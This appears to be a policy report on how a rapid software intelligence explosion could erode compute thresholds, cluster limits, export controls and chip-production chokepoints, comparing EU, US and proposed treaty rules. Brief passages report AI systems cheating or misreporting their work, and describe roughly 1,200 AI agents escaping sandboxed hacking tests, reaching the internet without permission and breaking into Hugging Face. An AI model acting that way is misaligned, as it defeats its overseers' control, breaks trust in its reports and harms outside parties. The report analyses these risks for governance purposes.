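Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips hardly grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. They collected wages, headcounts, GPU rental prices and compute figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

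ln(research compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity σ measures how strongly companies shift from labor to compute as compute gets cheaper. If σ is above 1, the two can replace each other, and many AI researchers could keep progress going with few extra chips. If σ is below 1, the researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depended on how they measured compute. With ordinary compute, σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion plausible. They also tried counting the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages. With this measure, σ was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without more compute. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they make experiments and the largest training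 runs more efficient by the same proportion.

Neither result deserves much confidence. The data cover only 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result in particular. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, since researchers can already extrapolate from quite small ones.

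This bottleneck should slow the erosion of thresholds less than it slows progress at the frontier. A company that wants to fit a known capability into a 10^25 FLOP run can test its methods at that size. The compute for one 10^27 FLOP run is enough for 100 such tests, or for 10,000 tests at 10^23 FLOP. Automated researchers could therefore keep lowering the compute needed for existing capabilities even after they no longer had enough chips to advance the frontier.

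Training also takes time. Large runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can improve a model by post-training without starting again. The delay matters because, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can't shoot up toward infinity unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. In the worked example, the last hundredfold fall takes less than two weeks. This end of the curve is the least believable part, because the AI systems would have to improve themselves several times in that period.

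### Ho's doubts and Davidson's reply

In the February essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives one reason to raise the estimates of r and another to lower them. Some older estimates assume that the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. If the true factor is 10, researchers have achieved more with their effort than those estimates imply, and r should be higher.

But much of the measured progress may have come from growing training runs, because the Transformer's gains increase with scale. Existing models of an intelligence explosion treat this progress as the result of research effort. With a fixed stock of chips, progress from larger training runs would mostly disappear.

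Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before and expects compute bottlenecks to be strong. He asks why nobody has already found large gains that need no extra training compute, if such gains are available. He concedes that far better AI researchers might find them, and that better training data may need less scale than better algorithms do. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%. At g = 10, that is an average speed-up of 5, and a hundredfold fall in compute requirements would take almost five months at a steady pace.

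Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, published on November 26, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. His starting point is the formula

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Scale dependence inflates the numerator of this fraction. In one of his examples, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Someone who measures the design's benefit after years of growth in training runs will credit its inventors with a much larger gain than they would achieve on a fixed number of chips.

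Davidson then supposes that a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The company divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports a gain of about 3.3×. To simulate an explosion, it should instead try the 2026 methods at the old size of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5×. The correction is modest because training compute grew only threefold between the two models.

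A modest correction can still matter when r is close to 1. Growth rates are logarithmic, and ln 2.5 / ln 3.3 is about 0.76, so the correction in this example would lower r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.9 would fall to 1.4, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which is too low to sustain an explosion. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress. His reply is weaker for the public estimates of r, because they draw on longer periods in which training compute grew far more than threefold. He asks AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

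Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might also overlook methods that help only at large scale. Davidson and James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's 2026 podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*.

Scale dependence also lengthens the times in the table, though not by much. Suppose every new method favors large runs as strongly as the Transformer did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.42. A method that cuts compute by a factor of G in the largest runs then cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of only G^(1/1.42). If g is measured at the frontier, each time in the table becomes 42% longer, so 24 days becomes about five weeks.

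### What automated research has achieved so far

AI systems already do a large share of the work at leading companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce published research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark for this task 15 months later.

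GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misreport what they did. None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes, because a company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring that. Lorica (2026) summarizes it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models.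 METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Other causes have produced similar jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. But METR's comparison period began in March 2024, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so nearly all of it came after that jump, and the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

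A doubling in the pace of model improvement implies a somewhat larger value of a, because part of normal progress comes from bigger training runs. If Anthropic's training compute grows fivefold a year and that growth hasn't accelerated, software had to supply all the extra progress:

a = 2 + ln 5 / ln g

This gives 2.7 if g is 10 and 3.5 if g is 3. At those speeds, the fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would take 9 or 15 months, respectively. The calculation is rough and applies to one company, but it suggests that the first column of the table is already too slow for the leading companies. Both speeds are still far short of the last column.

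How much more automation the last column would take depends on how much faster researchers must work to speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic's estimate was close to 40 times. If the same relation holds at higher speeds, then under Redwood Research's guess, researchers would have to work about 200 times as fast for progress to be ten times as fast, and about 2,700 times as fast for progress to be 30 times as fast. Under Anthropic's estimate, the tenfold speed-up alone would require them to work about 200,000 times as fast. METR's result fits Redwood Research's guess better, unless researchers' productivity rose about tenfold after the release of Mythos Preview.

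With thousands of human researchers today and perhaps 20 million AI researchers after full automation, a factor of 2,700 isn't absurd. But adding workers in parallel helps less than speeding them up, because some steps have to follow others. A tenfold speed-up therefore looks possible after full automation, while a sustained thirtyfold speed-up would need nearly every uncertain assumption to turn out in its favor. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

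### Private and public efficiency

All of these speed-ups take place inside a company, but a threshold meant to contain small developers fails only when those developers can use the new methods. METR's assessment gives direct evidence that speeding up research inside a company is different from giving small developers its methods. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is hard to see in released models alone and becomes clear only when METR includes the internal ones.

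If new methods take d years to get out, the leading company needs less compute than outsiders by a factor of

gap = g^(a × d)

With a six-month delay and g = 10, the gap is about 3× at the normal pace of research. At ten times that pace it is 100,000×, if that much improvement is possible. A short delay therefore protects thresholds far better during a takeoff than before it. A leak during a takeoff would also be far more damaging, because outsiders would receive years of savings at once.

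New methods and capabilities can get out in at least five ways.

| Route | What gets out | Probable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods or finished models | None once the company decides to publish |
| Theft | Weights, code or research notes | Hours to copy, after an unknown time to break in |
| Distillation | Capabilities, but not the methods behind them | Days to weeks after a model goes on sale |
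| Staff moves | Methods | Weeks to months |
| Independent rediscovery | Methods | Months at the normal pace of research |

Publication is the fastest way for advances to spread and the easiest for a company to block. Z.ai's planned delay for GLM-5.3 was only two weeks. The leading American companies already keep most of their training methods secret, and a company would have even more reason to do so during a takeoff.

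Theft could be almost as fast. A one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte, about the size of the top open-weight models, in a little over two hours. A description of a training method is far smaller. Breaking in is the slow part, and how long it takes depends on the company's security. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that suggests the AI systems themselves could be a weak point. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on hacking tests, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

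Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Once a model is on sale, rivals can start within a day, as MiniMax did with Claude, and the fine-tuning takes little compute. But Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant AI systems internally first, and while a model stays internal, nobody outside the company can distill it. The student's developer also doesn't learn from distillation how to train the next model with less compute.

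It is harder to estimate how quickly methods spread when researchers change employers. The move itself takes time, and although a researcher can explain a method on the first day of a new job, the new team still has to rebuild the software and data. This route may weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will understand the methods well enough to take them elsewhere.

Independent rediscovery has been quick in the past. Ho notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, probably with some help from distillation. But DeepSeek was working at about the same pace as everyone else. If the leader worked 30 times as fast, a follower at the normal pace would need two years to find what the leader found in 24 days. The gap would be smaller if the follower could rent or download AI researchers almost as good as the leader's, though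 it would still have fewer chips to run them on.

Outsiders also need time to train a model. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten months on 1,000 H100s. A group with 100 of these chips can finish in a month only when the requirement falls to about 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders who use a stolen or published model avoid this delay.

### How fast can governments respond?

Governments act much more slowly than any of these routes would unfold. Chan and colleagues write that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments would have to prepare them before an explosion began. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that most of the methods they reviewed for checking compliance with a treaty need years of research. One kind of secure processor for monitoring AI chips could probably be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Inspectors could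 start counting chips in data centers immediately if governments let them in.

Noticing the problem also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had unusually deep access to the company's data and published the review on November 5, almost four months later. With g = 10 and a speed-up of 10, the compute needed for a capability would fall more than a thousandfold in that time.

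At the normal pace of 10× a year, a hundredfold fall in compute requirements takes two years, about as long as developing the secure processor. At ten times that pace, it would take about ten weeks, less time than most governments need to draft a rule. Slowing AI research could give them more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is still less time than most of the preparations Scher and Thiergart describe would take.

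A takeoff would compress years of erosion into weeks for the leading company if AI systems do nearly all the research, r stays well above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, and the speed-up reaches 24-fold or more. Even in Chan and colleagues' example, that happens only after more than a year of slower acceleration. For everyone else to see the same erosion in weeks, the new methods would also have to leak within weeks, work in small training runs and reach someone with enough chips to use them quickly. That combination is possible but unlikely without theft or deliberate publication. More probably, outsiders would see little change for months while the leader's compute requirement falls a hundredfold or more, then gain most of that saving at once when the methods get out.

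## Which thresholds and chokepoints would fail first?

A compute threshold stops covering a capability once developers can reach it with less compute than the threshold, and the gap remains until someone lowers the threshold. If new methods spread suddenly, how quickly the threshold can be lowered matters as much as where it started. The European Commission could lower its threshold within months. The main AI safety bill in the US Congress would let the regulator raise the bill's threshold but never lower it.

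### The European Union's 10^25 presumption

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Heim and Koessler cite a recital in the Act under which the compute total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and anything else meant to improve the model before deployment. The compute used to generate a teacher model's answers for distillation should therefore count as synthetic data generation, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. It also leaves out inference after release, although a model that reasons for longer can often do more.

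These counting rules matter less than the level of the threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 took about 4,800 GPU-months to train, even when R1's own training is included. That is less than half of the EU's threshold of 10,000.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. For the best model distilled from R1, one pass through the training examples from R1 took less than a thousandth as much compute as the distilled model's own pre-training.

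Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. At the central guess of 10× a year, the compute needed for a capability falls 1.8-fold in three months, so the procedure is fast enough for normal times. If research went ten times as fast and outsiders had the methods, it would fall about 300-fold in three months, not counting the time needed to draft the act.

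The Commission can act faster against a single model by designating it as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This makes the European rule more flexible than a fixed threshold, but someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it.

### American laws and bills

President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order didn't mention fine-tuning, synthetic data or distillation. It also covered clusters of machines in one place that could exceed 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s.

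The Commerce Department could update these figures without a new law. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a similar arrangement for legislation, in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency keeps a more technical one current. But an executive order is easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary for developers. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), it asks them to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before wider release.

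California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention distillation, synthetic data or inference. A state department must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

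New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Even that clause would have missed some strong distilled models. For example, pre-training and fine-tuning the best model distilled from R1 cost about $4.6 million, at $1.80 an hour for an H100.

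*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that both state laws put duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have put duties on compute providers, which can see large runs that developers don't report.

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Its threshold is 10^26, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in nearly the same words as California's law. Under this wording, someone who fine-tunes a published model seems to have to count the compute from its original training run, while someone who distills a closed model doesn't have to count any of that model's training compute.

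The duties also depend on the size of the company. A summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, describes a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" one as having more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Both tests cover the previous three years. Only large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that trains a model just above 10^26 FLOP for about $130 million could escape this duty.

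The bill's procedure for updating the threshold is its greatest weakness in a takeoff. A Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. But the official could only raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which would take another act of Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse in January if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

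Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It would cover developers whose models exceed 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

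| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data | Teacher's training compute | Who could lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Not mentioned | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | State legislature |
| American order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Commerce Department |
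| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Congress |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | 10^25 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, with yearly agency review |

### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the bill's threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

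Advocates of stricter rules attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A law with a low threshold can still impose only light duties, because the threshold just determines which developers have them.

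The argument resumed on November 30, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, links the essay's timing to Democrats taking control of Congress in January. Amodei calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

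Sacks replied the same day, saying that leading models use 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives the economic argument that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect the current leaders.

Sacks is right that a 10^25 FLOP training run is no longer large. It costs roughly $7–13 million at current rental prices, which many startups can afford, and the price halves about every two years as chips improve. But the revenue and spending test in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all startups. A small company could therefore train a dangerous model above the threshold and have no duties under the framework.

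The objection is weaker where it assumes that a model far behind the frontier is safe enough to ignore. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks, though its pre-training probably took less than 10^25 FLOP. Unless post-training added a lot of compute, GLM-5.3 falls below even the threshold that Sacks considers too low. Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would limit the rule to the leading developers, as Sacks wants, but regulators could then learn very little from it about developers that are catching up.

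### Are thresholds good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler would expect a threshold only to select GLM-5.3 for testing, not to settle whether it is dangerous. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Risk estimates, capability tests and effective compute all track danger better than training compute does, but regulators can't measure them as easily or as early. Heim and Koessler consider Sara Hooker's criticism of thresholds useful but say it misrepresents how existing rules use them, since most of those rules only require reports and tests.

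The argument works well for harmless models that a filter selects by mistake, because testing clears them and the developer loses only some time and money. It works poorly when the filter misses a dangerous model, since nobody is then required to test it, and these misses become more common as efficiency improves.

Post-training weakens compute thresholds because it can greatly improve a model while adding little to its total training compute. In the cases Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14%. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. For example, Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's large improvement over GLM-5.2 in developing attack code entirely to post-training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because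 scaling laws are based on it, fine-tuning uses little compute, and developers may fine-tune one model many times. Including post-training, as the EU and California do, hardly changes the total.

Other critics doubt that regulators should keep relying on training compute at all. The policy writer Dean Ball warned in 2024 that decentralized training would make thresholds hard to enforce. In 2025 Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, partly because training compute had become a worse guide to what a model can do. In a joint article, Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind raise the related problem that when a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

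These criticisms apply more to using thresholds to find every dangerous model than to using them to find the leading developers, since nobody has reached the frontier without very large training runs. A company's spending would identify most of the same developers, but a compute threshold lets developers know before a run begins whether the rule will apply.

### Why a fixed number errs in two directions

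A compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time, because developers differ so much in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency differed about 40-fold between models even within one company. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP with the best training recipe and 4 × 10^26 FLOP with a poor one. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers every model with the capability, but it also covers models trained with the poor recipe on too little compute to have it. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP still covers some of those harmless models, and it misses dangerous models trained with the best recipe on less compute.

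After a year of tenfold efficiency gains, training a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP with the best recipe and 4 × 10^25 with the poor one. A threshold of 10^25 now exempts dangerous models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but still covers harmless ones trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover those dangerous models, along with many more harmless ones. Raising it would exempt more models of both kinds.

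Growing training budgets add to the unnecessary burden by pushing more models over the thresholds. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will exceed even 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower thresholds as algorithms improve, but also to raise them if covered models turn out to be safe, if cheaper compute brings in too many small developers, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks.

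Two open-weight models illustrate both errors. The largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the EU's compute threshold to train. GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking, but its pre-training probably took less compute than the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold as budgets grow. This would spare developers unnecessary burdens but wouldn't catch dangerous models that fall below the threshold, which would be the more urgent problem in a takeoff.

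### Losing the warning and losing containment

Compute thresholds can serve two purposes, and they would stop serving them at different times. One is to warn governments when a developer first reaches a dangerous capability. The other is to contain that capability by keeping developers from training or spreading models that have it.

In 2026, governments had warning months before containment failed. They knew by April what Mythos Preview could do, mainly because Anthropic announced it voluntarily. A well-run reporting rule could have given them the same information. Containment failed in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The FRONTIER Act requires a new risk assessment for the release of a model's weights, but only for models above 10^26 FLOP.

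If a threshold no longer gives a government warning, the government can lower it, test more models or require companies to report on their internal work, but it can't recall weights once they are published. GLM-5.3 fits on six H100s, so neither a training threshold nor a rule on large clusters prevents people from using it.

Thresholds should normally remain useful for early warning for longer, because the leading companies keep training bigger models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover the strongest systems, whose training runs are around 10^27. That could change in a software intelligence explosion. Very large runs can take months, so a company that wanted to improve its models quickly might prefer many small ones. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP, below that threshold, in about three days. If efficiency had risen a hundredfold, each of those runs could produce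 a model as capable as one that once took 10^27.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by the compute used to build it, and requires a large developer's safety plan to cover each of its frontier models. A new internal model trained with 10^25 FLOP would not be covered, even if it were the most capable in the world. The developer would still have duties for its older, larger models, so regulators would know which company to ask. But they could miss the new capability unless the law also required reports on smaller models.

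### Which controls are most exposed?

The table ranks the controls from most to least exposed to a rapid fall in compute requirements.

| Control | What weakens it | Value as a warning | Value for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training threshold | Efficiency, post-training, distillation | High while the leaders' runs stay above it | Already low for some hacking skills |
| Limit on cluster size | Efficiency, low-precision training, linked small sites | Moderate, because it reveals large sites | Lasts until a few exempt sites are enough |
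| Chip export controls | Efficiency, smuggling, rental abroad | Low | Limits how much AI a country can run, more than which models it can train |
| Control of chip production | Rival factories, chips already sold | Low | Same kind of limit, but harder to get around |

Training thresholds would fail first because they can fail without any physical change. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls 10× a year, a threshold of 10^26 stops covering the most efficient developers almost immediately. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would last one year, and the ban at 10^24 in MIRI's proposed treaty would last two. If research goes ten times as fast and the methods spread immediately, those periods shrink to about five and ten weeks.

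Cluster limits hold somewhat longer because training on an exempt cluster also takes time. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s can do 192 GPU-months of work in a year. The compute needed for the same capability would fall to that level after about 33 months at the normal pace, or 14 weeks at ten times that pace, and training would then take another year. Eight linked clusters could do the equivalent of about 1,000 GPU-months in a year, after allowing for Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss. The requirement would fall to that level after two years, or ten weeks at the faster pace. Low-precision training would shorten these periods further.

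A definition that covers only machines in one place, like the one in the 2023 order, is especially easy to avoid. A company could divide 100,000 H100s between two sites, and neither site would reach the reporting threshold. Inspectors who track every chip from the factory would have a much better chance of finding a divided project.

Export controls apply to hardware, so they don't depend on anyone counting the compute behind a model. The October 2023 US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Because the formula includes the number of bits, a chip doesn't score higher for working at lower precision. But the score leaves out memory, which often determines how well a chip runs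 a trained model.

The Commerce Department can change export rules quickly, and some of its changes have taken effect on publication. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to tighten the controls and supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). But even quick rule changes can't retrieve chips that have already left the country, and companies may be able to rent chips in third countries.

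Falling compute requirements weaken export controls as much as thresholds if the goal is to keep a particular capability from a large rival. Pre-training GLM-5.3 would have taken about three months on 1,200 to 2,400 H100s. The $3 billion of suspected smuggling through Malaysia would buy about 75,000 GPUs, assuming each costs $40,000 including its share of the server. A single project with all of them could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six weeks, even without further efficiency gains. However, many buyers probably share them.

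Export controls are less likely to fail first than the other two because they also limit how many copies a rival can run, how many experiments it can try and how quickly it can use leaked methods. A sudden efficiency gain helps every chip owner, but the side with more chips can still do more with it. That advantage matters in military and economic competition, but it offers little protection against an attack that needs only one copy of a model.

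Control of chip production is the least exposed chokepoint because even a software intelligence explosion wouldn't immediately produce new lithography machines, factories or high-bandwidth memory. ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers are also easier to monitor than thousands of chip buyers. A rival government can build its own supply chain, but that takes years.

However, production controls work slowly and leave existing chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's raw computing capacity for AI grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth would otherwise have continued, stopping AI chip production would leave the world with about 15% of the expected capacity after two years. Over the same two years, a tenfold yearly efficiency gain would cut the compute needed for a known capability a hundredfold. Stopping production would greatly reduce how much AI the world could run, but people could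 still train or run many dangerous models on the chips they already had.

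## Can the rules be redesigned to keep up?

A government whose threshold no longer covers a dangerous capability can lower the threshold, base the rule on something other than training compute, or try to slow the research that weakens it. A takeoff would severely strain all three approaches. For example, a new method might cut the training compute for a dangerous capability from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP within a few weeks, and other developers might soon learn it. At the central guess of a 10× reduction per year, the same fall would take a year.

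### Thresholds that fall with efficiency

A law could lower its own threshold on a schedule. If the threshold starts at F₀ and lawmakers expect compute requirements to fall by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is

F = F₀ / g^t

The table starts at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that g is 10 and that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour.

| Years | Threshold (FLOP) | GPU-months | Cost of a run at the threshold | Who could afford it |
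|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | $130 million | Leading companies |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10,000 | $13 million | Well-funded startups |
| 2 | 10^24 | 1,000 | $1.3 million | Small companies |
| 3 | 10^23 | 100 | $130,000 | University research groups |
| 4 | 10^22 | 10 | $13,000 | Groups of volunteers |
| 5 | 10^21 | 1 | $1,300 | Many hobbyists |

A schedule for lowering the threshold gives developers years of notice and needs no further votes, but within a few years it covers people lawmakers never meant to regulate. Requiring a short report might still be reasonable at 10^23 FLOP, while a ban or a costly audit at that level would stop a lot of ordinary research.

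Lowering limits on cluster size would affect ordinary users even sooner. If the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's proposed treaty fell 10× a year, it would reach a single H100 after 14 months, or after two and a half years at 3× a year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers if these became dangerous, and think it would be wrong to try.

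The scheduled rate is also a guess. If lawmakers assume 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, after two years the threshold has fallen by a factor of 9 and the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of 100. Even a schedule with the right average rate lags behind a sudden tenfold drop in the compute requirement, because a threshold that falls 10× a year falls only 17% in a month.

A regulator could instead measure efficiency and lower the threshold to match, but that requires compute figures that developers rarely publish. MIRI's proposed treaty would give its technical body much better data. Developers would need approval for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and would have to show inspectors their code and data and provide copies of the model on request. The technical body could test those models to see how capable a model each amount of compute now produces.

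The head of that body could then change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is much faster than the EU process, which gives institutions three months to object to a new threshold. It could cope with a sudden gain that inspectors knew about, but not with a method that a company or government had found in secret.

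Some researchers would tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to 14–16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of new models each year. The relative threshold limits the regulatory burden by rising with the largest run, but this makes containment worse, so it suits a regulator who only wants to follow the leading models. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at least seven times the estimated pre-training compute of GLM-5.3.

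### Triggers based on tested capability

A rule could apply to any model that can, for example, build a working attack on an up-to-date browser, regardless of how much compute went into the model. Efficiency gains don't weaken such a rule. Epoch AI gives another reason to look beyond training compute: a model's abilities also depend on the tools it can use after release, such as a coding environment or web search.

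The drawback of limiting capabilities directly is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI's researchers would prefer capability limits, but they chose compute limits for this reason. Testing a model after training is good enough for a rule about publishing weights, but much less useful for a rule meant to keep a dangerous model from existing, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

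Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that researchers don't know how to translate a score into a level of risk. A regulator would also have to keep testing models after their release, because someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it far more capable.

Countries that distrust each other would also need to know that they were testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart describe using a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and checking that the tested weights match the ones in use. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

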